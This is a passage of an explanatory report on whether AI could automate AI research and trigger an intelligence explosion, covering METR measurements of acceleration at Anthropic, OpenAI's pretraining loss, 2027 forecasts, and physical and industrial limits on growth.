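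Automating AI research would not end the shortage of chips. If AI did all the research and the adjustment for computing were right, the loop's strength would rise only to between 0.42 and 0.63, which is still too low. If small experiments were a good enough substitute for large ones, it would be 1.26 to 1.89. The lasting disagreement is therefore mostly about σ, for which the only direct estimates are 2.58 and roughly zero.

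Loops below the threshold also speed up progress as long as companies keep buying chips. In the same model, if s is the strength of the loop, it eventually multiplies the pace that growth in chips and staff would sustain without it by

1/(1 − s).

A feedback strength of 0.15 would eventually multiply the pace of progress by about 1.2, a strength of 0.5 by 2, and a strength of 0.9 by 10. The closer the loop is to the threshold, the more doublings it takes to approach the final pace, so the tenfold speedup at 0.9 would arrive gradually. Even a loop that never sustains itself could account for most of the progress in AI.

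## What measured AI progress shows and how far it can be extrapolated

AI models have improved faster since 2024 than before, and measurements from inside two leading companies suggest that progress sped up again in late 2025 or early 2026. Several forecasters have extended these trends and now expect AI to automate AI research in 2027. The evidence that progress has sped up is fairly good, but the evidence about why is weaker. The forecasts also depend heavily on how long the new pace lasts.

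### Time horizons

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced a measure called the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. The models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a minute or two and usually fail at the longest ones. METR fits a curve of each model's success rate against human working time, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

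METR first estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update with more models, which gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released since 2024, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The estimate depends on where the trend starts. Tadepalli's figure for the period since 2023 was 131 days, a little over four months.

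METR is running short of tasks that are hard enough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once a model can do nearly all of them, its estimated time horizon depends on a handful of long tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, METR's Joel Becker says the staff are "increasingly nervous" about their published figures, referring to the extremely wide range of possible values for Claude Opus 4.6. By November 2026, METR was mentioning the problem in the title of its quarterly update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

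### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's most important study looked at how fast Anthropic was producing better models, rather than at the time horizons of finished ones. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

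The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Roughly, the index assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability so that the gap between them predicts how well the model does on that benchmark. Researchers can then compare models tested on different benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports how the pace of improvement since October 2025 compares with the pace from March 2024 until then.

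| Estimate | Pace (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the old pace. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

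METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, but stresses how uncertain this is. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

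Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most useful. The company said it wanted to avoid giving other AI developers information that could speed them up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to judge the cause.

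METR's judgement still deserves some weight because the result surprised people who had studied the subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's interests are mixed, since a high figure could please investors but also invite regulation. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was about to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down.

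### Other explanations for the speed-up

A single strong model can make a trend look steeper. Anthropic's public models alone would be consistent with one jump at Mythos, its largest model, and no change in the underlying pace. That explanation is hard to maintain when unreleased models are included. dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if progress is also 1.63 times faster afterwards.

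*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos may have used unusually large amounts of computing power, in which case progress would slow again once computing power returned to its trend. The essay reports finding no reliable estimates of that computing power. METR saw the internal figures and rejected faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster progress, so its view should count for more.

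Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 may be the same one-time gain that OpenAI got a year earlier from reasoning models, which work through problems step by step after heavy reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced these models. Anthropic's pace didn't increase then, but doubled in late 2025. A shared one-time gain would explain why both companies sped up by a similar factor, and why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes all developers.

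METR partly agrees, since it attributes some of the initial speed-up to causes other than AI. The dispute is over why Anthropic's progress is still fast a year later. If the reason is reinforcement learning, the pace should settle at about twice the old one, whereas if it is AI's help with research, the pace should keep rising as AI gets better at research. Another year of data should make it much easier to tell which explanation is right.

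### What a doubled pace implies about the loop

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have far more than doubled researchers' productivity (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If each used to supply half of it and computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
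2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Cotra allows for a speed-up of 2 to 3, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so the required labour keeps growing. Cotra's estimate for today is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff say they get about 12 times as much done with AI, which is close to Cotra's figure. But the squaring in the second step magnifies any error in the starting point. If the overall pace has risen only 1.4-fold, and algorithms used to supply half of progress, then algorithms must be improving 1.8 times as fast, which requires only about three times as much labour. Self-reports are also weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without a tool. Thomas Kwa makes a more cautious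 calculation in METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled productivity.

The speed-up is stronger evidence about automation than about what happens after it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson now rates the first link much stronger than before and the third slightly stronger. For the second link, a doubling of the pace through extra labour is evidence against the strictest view of bottlenecks, in which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ near zero would imply that view.

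The evidence on the second link is limited because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout. Nobody has yet observed how fast a company progresses when its AI workforce grows but its stock of chips does not. Davidson therefore updated strongly towards early automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, and thinks the loop "could go either way".

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

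Language models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. For each word or fragment of a word, the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next, and the loss is

loss = average of −log(probability).

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 1 would have a loss, also called log-perplexity, of zero. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely options.

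Pachocki published OpenAI's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on 22 November. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Each reduction in loss usually takes more computing power than the last, so researchers would have expected a slowdown.

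There are several reasons not to read this as a sevenfold acceleration in AI:

- OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text from its own codebase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.
- OpenAI changed how its models divide text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this.
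- Loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

The last problem also affects the slow part of the record. The loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models improved greatly in other ways. The seven-times-steeper line therefore comes from comparing a year of rapid pretraining progress with a period when OpenAI made most of its progress outside pretraining.

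gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI spent about two years failing to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated gains at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If this is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. The loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in roughly four years, or a little under 0.06 a year.

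The forecast depends heavily on which trend is extrapolated. The loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at the recent pace, 14 months at the average pace and more than three years at the old pace.

It is also unclear why the sharp break appears in the loss but not in broader measures of what models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis of 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve, which should help outsiders check whether it shows the same pattern as OpenAI's.

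### How the data became a forecast for 2027

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project used that assessment to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives a similar figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. They judged the speed-up to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

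They then made the forecast in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit of each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
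| Davidson's simple model, assuming a software explosion | 2027 |
| Earlier AI Futures model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The first four methods are cautious in that they leave out any further speed-up from automation, which the last one includes. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the model gave a later date than February, because many of the runs kept before that were growing faster than the new requirement allowed.

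The dates agree well, but the methods are far from independent. Most use data from one company over about a year, and several use METR's estimate or the same staff reports. If AI contributes less at Anthropic than METR thinks, most of the dates move later. Davidson's method also assumes the software explosion that sceptics dispute.

Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Either the model or the new measurement may be wrong. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the speed-up really were 1.7 or more, and 20% of the time if it were smaller. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and someone who fully trusted the model would raise their probability of such a speed-up from 4% to only 14%.

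Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model had been wrong, which is reasonable because its inputs were largely guesses and METR had real data. But the model's error is also a reason to distrust the February date, which comes from the same model after at least 96% of its predictions were discarded. The remaining runs match one observation but have passed no other test, and the group says it could not reach strong conclusions about what the model had got wrong.

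The group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. In February, Kwa's simplified version of their model had predicted 99% automation of AI research around 2032, so estimates from closely related models moved by about five years in nine months.

Other forecasters shortened their timelines in the same month. Croxton reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Dwarkesh Patel, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, so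 Patel's revision does not rest only on METR's data.

Ege Erdil still expects a much longer wait than the AI Futures Project does, but does not dismiss an intelligence explosion within about two years. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate of 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

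### One trend at two speeds

The further a trend is extended, the more a small difference in its slope matters. The table starts from METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview in May 2026 (3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate) and shows when the time horizon would reach longer tasks if it doubled every seven months, as in METR's first estimate, or every three and a half months.

| Task length (skilled-human working time) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
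|---|---|---|---|
| A week (40 hours) | 3.7 | mid-2028 | mid-2027 |
| A month (167 hours) | 5.7 | September 2029 | January 2028 |
| A year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | October 2031 | January 2029 |

Halving the doubling time halves the wait, so the gap between the two columns grows as the tasks get longer. An error in the starting point matters less. If Mythos Preview's true figure were half as long, every date would come one doubling time later, which is seven months at most.

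Nobody knows which row corresponds to automated AI research. Someone who thinks it requires AI that can do month-long tasks and someone who thinks it requires year-long tasks would forecast dates 12 months apart on the fast trend and 25 months apart on the slow one. METR's measurements can't settle that disagreement, because they show the length of tasks AI can do, not the length of tasks research requires.

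The projection also assumes that the doublings continue. Most growth processes eventually slow down and trace an S-curve. In the simplest case,

growth rate = g × (1 − level/ceiling),

where g is the early growth rate. When the level is far below the ceiling, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. Suppose something starts at 1% of its ceiling and at first doubles every year. After three years it is at 7.5% of the ceiling, where pure exponential growth would have taken it to 8%. After seven years it is at 56%, and the exponential would be at 128%.

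A difference between 7.5 and 8 is much smaller than the uncertainty in a time horizon. Early data are therefore almost no help in working out where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. Sceptics who say that "every exponential is an S-curve" are usually right in the end, but they can't predict from that alone when growth will slow. A long trend can also consist of several S-curves, with a new method taking over as an old one stops producing gains. At OpenAI, reinforcement learning took over in this way while pretraining stalled.

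Pretraining loss must stay above zero, because no one could predict every line of a program from the lines before it. If it kept falling by 0.156 a year from 0.76, it would reach zero in just under five years. The decline must slow before then, though AI could change a great deal first.

### Inputs that cannot keep growing

AI companies have made much of their progress by spending more. Ho and Whitfill found that OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spent $10 billion this year would be spending $100 trillion a year in about seven years. That is close to the world's annual output, and investors would stop funding that growth long before then.

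If growth in inputs accounted for half of a trend's growth rate and then stopped, the doubling time would double. A time horizon that had been doubling every three and a half months would go back to doubling every seven. A trend line fitted to past results can't predict this slowdown because it leaves out the inputs.

Some inputs have grown quickly only because they started small. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that time horizons began doubling faster because companies increased the computing power they use for reinforcement learning until it was close to what they use for pretraining. Once the two are similar, that source of rapid growth ends. The comment estimates that this increase would put progress less than a year ahead of the older trend.

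Companies can also get better results by letting a model work longer on each problem, but this makes each use more expensive. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that longer working time explains little of the recent improvement. One reader suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizons do. If it does, the trend can't last at those prices.

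Faster growth in inputs does not explain METR's main result, because growth in Anthropic's training compute did not speed up. But steady growth in inputs still supports the pace of progress. Naam estimates that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. If that remains true, progress will slow when spending slows.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks, like nearly all benchmarks, have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. AI companies can use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, so models improve most where testing is easiest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed none. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies have trained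 for less heavily.

An AI agent can also pass a test without being able to do the job. METR's *Notes* summarises an experiment in which software project maintainers reviewed changes written by AI agents. The changes had all passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

A gap of this kind delays a forecast only modestly if it stays constant. If time horizons on real work are a tenth as long as on METR's tasks, real work lags by 3.3 doublings, which is a year on the fast trend and nearly two years on the slow one. The delay could be much longer if the gap is widening, which would happen if progress were mostly confined to work that a computer can check. Results on WeirdML give some support to that view, but it is a single benchmark, and the study covers an earlier acceleration than the one at Anthropic.

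Measuring AI's contribution to actual research would avoid this problem. METR tried to do this at Anthropic, but its published figures still describe progress on well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though it remains unclear how far the results apply to more complex work.

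### Exponential inputs and linear gains

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general objection to extrapolation in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, but performance on many measures has improved only linearly. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, in which linear improvements required exponentially more computing power. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in inputs would produce only linear progress, and an explosion would require inputs to grow faster than exponentially.

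The usual reply is that whether progress is linear depends on the unit, and intelligence has no natural unit. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 Elo points to a program's rating. Eight doublings, or 256 times as much computing power, then add 400 points, and the program should outscore its original version by about 10 to 1. Eight more doublings add another 400 points and raise the ratio to about 100 to 1. As the number of doublings grows, the program's rating therefore rises linearly, while its scoring ratio against the original version rises exponentially.

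The same is true of AI models. Between GPT-4o and o3, pretraining loss hardly changed and the capability score rose by 17%, while the time horizon rose about tenfold in METR's original measurements, from nine minutes to an hour and a half. It would be pointless to argue over which of these is the true increase in intelligence.

This reply undermines both the conclusion that AI has made "only" linear progress and the believers' claim that an exponential time horizon proves intelligence is growing exponentially. Both sides need a unit that matters for the forecast. For an intelligence explosion, that unit is the amount of research AI gets done, and for explosive growth it is economic output. Loss fell only from 0.91 to 0.76 between GPT-4 and a model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. Mowshowitz records Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which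 level of loss.

Part of Thorstad's argument holds however one measures progress. If each step takes twice as much computing power as the last, progress stops when computing power stops growing, unless better software can substitute for more chips. That depends on whether the returns to research effort stay high enough when the number of chips is fixed. None of the trends measured so far come from a company with a fixed number of chips.

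## What physical limits allow and rule out

No trend in AI progress can continue forever. Physics limits how much computation a joule of energy can power and how much energy a planet can collect, which gives some idea of how far the trends could go. Both limits are so far above present technology that an intelligence explosion could be enormous without reaching them. The speed of an explosion depends on more ordinary things, such as how long it takes to build a factory or finish an experiment.

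### The energy cost of computation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information always releases some heat. A computer that resets a memory cell to zero, whatever the cell held before, erases one bit. The least energy this can take is

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the Landauer limit is

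1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

At this limit, one joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, would erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Real chips use far more energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of that year, performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. An operation such as multiplication takes in two numbers and returns one, so it has to erase some bits. The research group Forethought assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits.

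The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how much computation it does. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating how much computation would be enough to match the brain. Plausible estimates ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough.

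| | Joules per operation | Multiple of the Landauer limit (ten bits erased) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 25 million |
| Brain, at 10¹³ operations per second | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 70 million |
| Brain, at 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 700,000 |
| Brain, at 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7,000 |

Carlsmith's central estimate makes the brain about 36 times as energy-efficient as the H100. At the low end of the range the chip is more efficient, and at the high end the brain is 3,600 times as efficient. *More than MACs* (2025) separately estimates, by counting signals between neurons, that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips it surveys fall below the lower figure, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach it. The brain may therefore be only modestly more energy-efficient per operation.

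The human brain runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, so physical limits allow human-level intelligence at that power. Evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible design, so a better one is probably possible.

Engineers are unlikely to get very close to the Landauer limit with ordinary circuits. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) points out that the limit applies to idealised, very slow computation, and that the best current logic gates typically use about 100,000 times as much energy. Cooling the computer doesn't help, because pumping the heat back up to room temperature uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go below the limit, but no one has built a practical AI chip that way.

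The gap also depends on what is counted. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy use of AI hardware at 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the thermodynamic minimum, because it compares the energy used for each fragment of text with the few bits in that fragment. That comparison would be right only if choosing the text took no computation.

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a far higher limit of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a kilogram of matter, if all its mass became energy for computing. A current AI chip performs about 10¹⁵. If chip speeds doubled every year, they would take almost 120 years to reach this limit, so it doesn't help in choosing between forecasts for the next few decades.

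### Room left in chips and software

The practical limits are much closer. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips (the kind in nearly all computers) could become. They added up the two main energy costs of an operation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy = switches × energy per switch + wires × energy per wire.

A very simple 4-bit multiplier has to switch about 30 transistors, but a real chip might need to switch up to 3,000. Each reliable switch takes at least ten times the Landauer limit in energy, and perhaps several hundred times. Ho and colleagues drew these and the other inputs at random from plausible ranges, and their central estimate of the limit was about 200 times the H100's efficiency. That estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement is probably between 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

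*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a more pessimistic assessment. It reports that the energy per operation has fallen more than a trillionfold since the 1940s, but that progress is flattening near a floor usually put at about 10⁻¹³ joules. That would leave room for only a sevenfold improvement on the H100. But the floor can't apply to every kind of operation, because Nvidia's 2026 chips use about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for a 4-bit operation, going by the company's peak figures as collected in Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026). Those chips are still almost 200 times less efficient than Ho and colleagues' limit for 4-bit operations.

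Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) combines the estimate for chips with rougher estimates for software and chip production. The right-hand column below shows how long each kind of improvement could last at about its recent pace. The calculation assumes that each year software efficiency triples and AI's power use doubles. For chips, it uses the 40% yearly gain from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

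| Kind of improvement | Room left | Years at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software | a trillionfold | 25 |
| Chips, with current technology | 200-fold | 16 |
| Chips, down to the Landauer limit | 3 million-fold | 44 |
| Number of chips, using energy on Earth | 300,000-fold | 18 |

The software figure is the most important for an intelligence explosion and the least certain. Forethought estimates that a brain performs 10²⁴ operations in about 30 years of learning, at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Comparing this with a future training run of 10²⁹ operations suggests that AI could learn about 100,000 times (five orders of magnitude) more efficiently. Forethought then adds four to ten orders of magnitude, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning method. The total is nine to fifteen orders of magnitude, with a midpoint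 of twelve.

This estimate depends on Carlsmith's uncertain figure for the brain. If the brain does as few as 10¹³ or as many as 10¹⁷ operations per second, the range widens to between seven and seventeen orders of magnitude. The comparison is also imprecise, because a language model learns far more facts than any person but needs much more text to do it. Forethought calls the work a rough note.

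Even the low end, seven orders of magnitude, would take about 15 years to use up at the current pace, or a year and a half at ten times that pace. The known limits therefore don't rule out a software intelligence explosion that compresses more than a decade of progress into two years. But they suggest that such an explosion would run out of improvements within a few years unless it also led to better chips or more of them.

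### How much energy is available

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, according to Sharma. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, put the sunlight reaching Earth at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 10,000 times as much. This is a reasonable ceiling on energy use even for a civilisation with nuclear fusion, because a planet that releases much more heat than it gets from the sun becomes too hot to live on.

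The time to reach the ceiling is

years = ln(10,000) / ln(1 + yearly growth rate).

At 2.3% growth, this is 9.21/0.0227, or about 400 years. The last column uses a lower ceiling of 10¹⁶ watts, about 5% of the sunlight.

| Growth in energy use | Years to all the sunlight | Years to 5% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% a year | 405 | 273 |
| 30% a year | 35 | 24 |
| Doubling every year | 13 | 9 |
| Doubling every month | 1.1 | 0.7 |

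The ceiling limits how large an economy on Earth can become and how long fast growth can last, but because it is the same in every row, it provides little information about which growth rate to expect. An economy whose energy use doubled every month would have to slow down or leave the planet after about a year. There is little point in estimating the ceiling more precisely, since a twentyfold error changes the time by only four years when energy use doubles yearly. Output could keep growing after energy use levelled off, but only if people got more value from each joule.

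The ceiling also allows a very large AI workforce. Sharma assumes that chips in practice deliver about 10¹² operations per joule. If an AI researcher needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it would use a kilowatt, and a million of them would use a gigawatt, about the output of one nuclear reactor. At the top of Carlsmith's range, a million would need 100 gigawatts. That is half a percent of the energy humanity uses, though building that many power stations would take years.

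### Why growth has to end

Robin Hanson and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, have used physical limits to argue that the present era of steady growth is itself very unusual. Karnofsky set out the argument in the essay "This Can't Go On" (2021). Growth of 2% a year sounds modest, but over 10,000 years it multiplies the economy by

1.02^10,000 ≈ 10⁸⁶.

The galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support 10¹⁶ economies the size of today's. Nobody could use the whole galaxy in that time, because it is about 100,000 light years across and nothing travels faster than light. Economic value can grow faster than the amount of matter used, since people can come to value the same atoms more, but it is hard to imagine a single atom worth more than everything people now produce.

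Growth at today's rate of about 2% a year can't last nearly as long as the 12,000 years since farming began. This undermines one popular reason for scepticism, that forecasts of an intelligence explosion must be wrong because they make our time special. Our time is already special, because growth was far below 2% for most of history and must be again for most of the future.

The argument gives no reason to expect an explosion, though. Steady growth could end in a slow decline, a collapse or a sudden acceleration, and all three are compatible with the limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy. The argument also gives almost no information about when steady growth will end. If we knew only that it had to end within 8,000 years, and every year was equally likely, the chance of it ending in the next 20 would be 0.25%.

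### How fast machines could copy themselves

An explosion can spread beyond computers only if physics allows fast growth there too, and biology suggests that it does. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, made this argument in a 2023 interview, and Davidson and Hadshar develop it in detail. They describe an "industrial explosion", in which robot factories build more robot factories. They expect it to start later and go more slowly than an intelligence explosion, partly because manufacturing a million robots would take years.

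Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, as some organisms do. Two fruit flies can become about 200 in eight days, which is a doubling time of little more than a day. Rats, which are smarter and stronger, need about six weeks to double, while some bacteria need only hours.

*The Industrial Explosion* calls the speed at which organisms multiply an upper bound on industrial growth. One reader objects that evolution is unlikely to have found the fastest possible design. The objection is fair, but a bigger weakness is that the comparison may overstate the possible speed, because bacteria and rats don't have to make microchips, steel or power cables. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts biology as proof that physical things can double very fast, but considers it weak evidence about an AI economy.

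Data on existing industry are more informative. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made only factories and machines, they could have doubled their buildings and equipment in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that robots working day and night, directed by capable AI, would cut this to about a year.

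The pace should then increase, because robots get cheaper to make as firms gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that in most industries the stock would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the stock, and the first doubling took a year, 100,000 humanoid robots would become 10¹⁴ in under five years. Powering that many would take about 5% of Earth's sunlight. The final doublings would take only hours, which is hard to believe when making robots requires steelworks. If no doubling could take less than three months, the same growth would take almost ten years.

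Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast the economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and firms reinvested everything they produced. The calculation uses US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. With 2017 technology and no new inventions, the economy would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if half the output went to consumers. This is good evidence about what factories can do, but an economy arranged this way doesn't exist yet. Binder expects the change to take several years, with electricity generation needing about four years for its first doubling.

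Technology designed for rapid growth could be faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from Binder's longer series, gives a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates how quickly solar power could reproduce itself. Today's panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, partly because they are built to last for decades. A minimal system designed to last one year, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of cable, could generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. The doubling time is between about ten days and a month after including the panel factories and construction delays. The design relies on a type of solar cell that no one yet makes at scale, and Binder concedes that robots and chips may be harder to multiply than power stations.

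### Building chip plants

Chips are the most likely obstacle, because making them requires some of the most complicated factories in the world. Even ordinary factories take one or two years to build, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

Construction time matters more the faster an economy grows. If g₀ is the growth rate that would be possible without delays, and new equipment starts work only after a fixed delay, the actual rate g satisfies

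g × e^(g × delay) = g₀.

The exponential term is what the investment could have grown into during the wait. The table shows the doubling times for two economies, assuming all equipment has the same delay.

| Delay | Would double in 12 months without delay | Would double in 1 month without delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 year | 19 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 8 months |

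A two-year construction delay would halve the growth rate of an economy that otherwise doubled every year, but an economy that otherwise doubled every month would grow eight times more slowly. Construction times are therefore a strong objection to monthly doubling, unless builders can also shorten the delays a great deal, but only a weak objection to yearly doubling.

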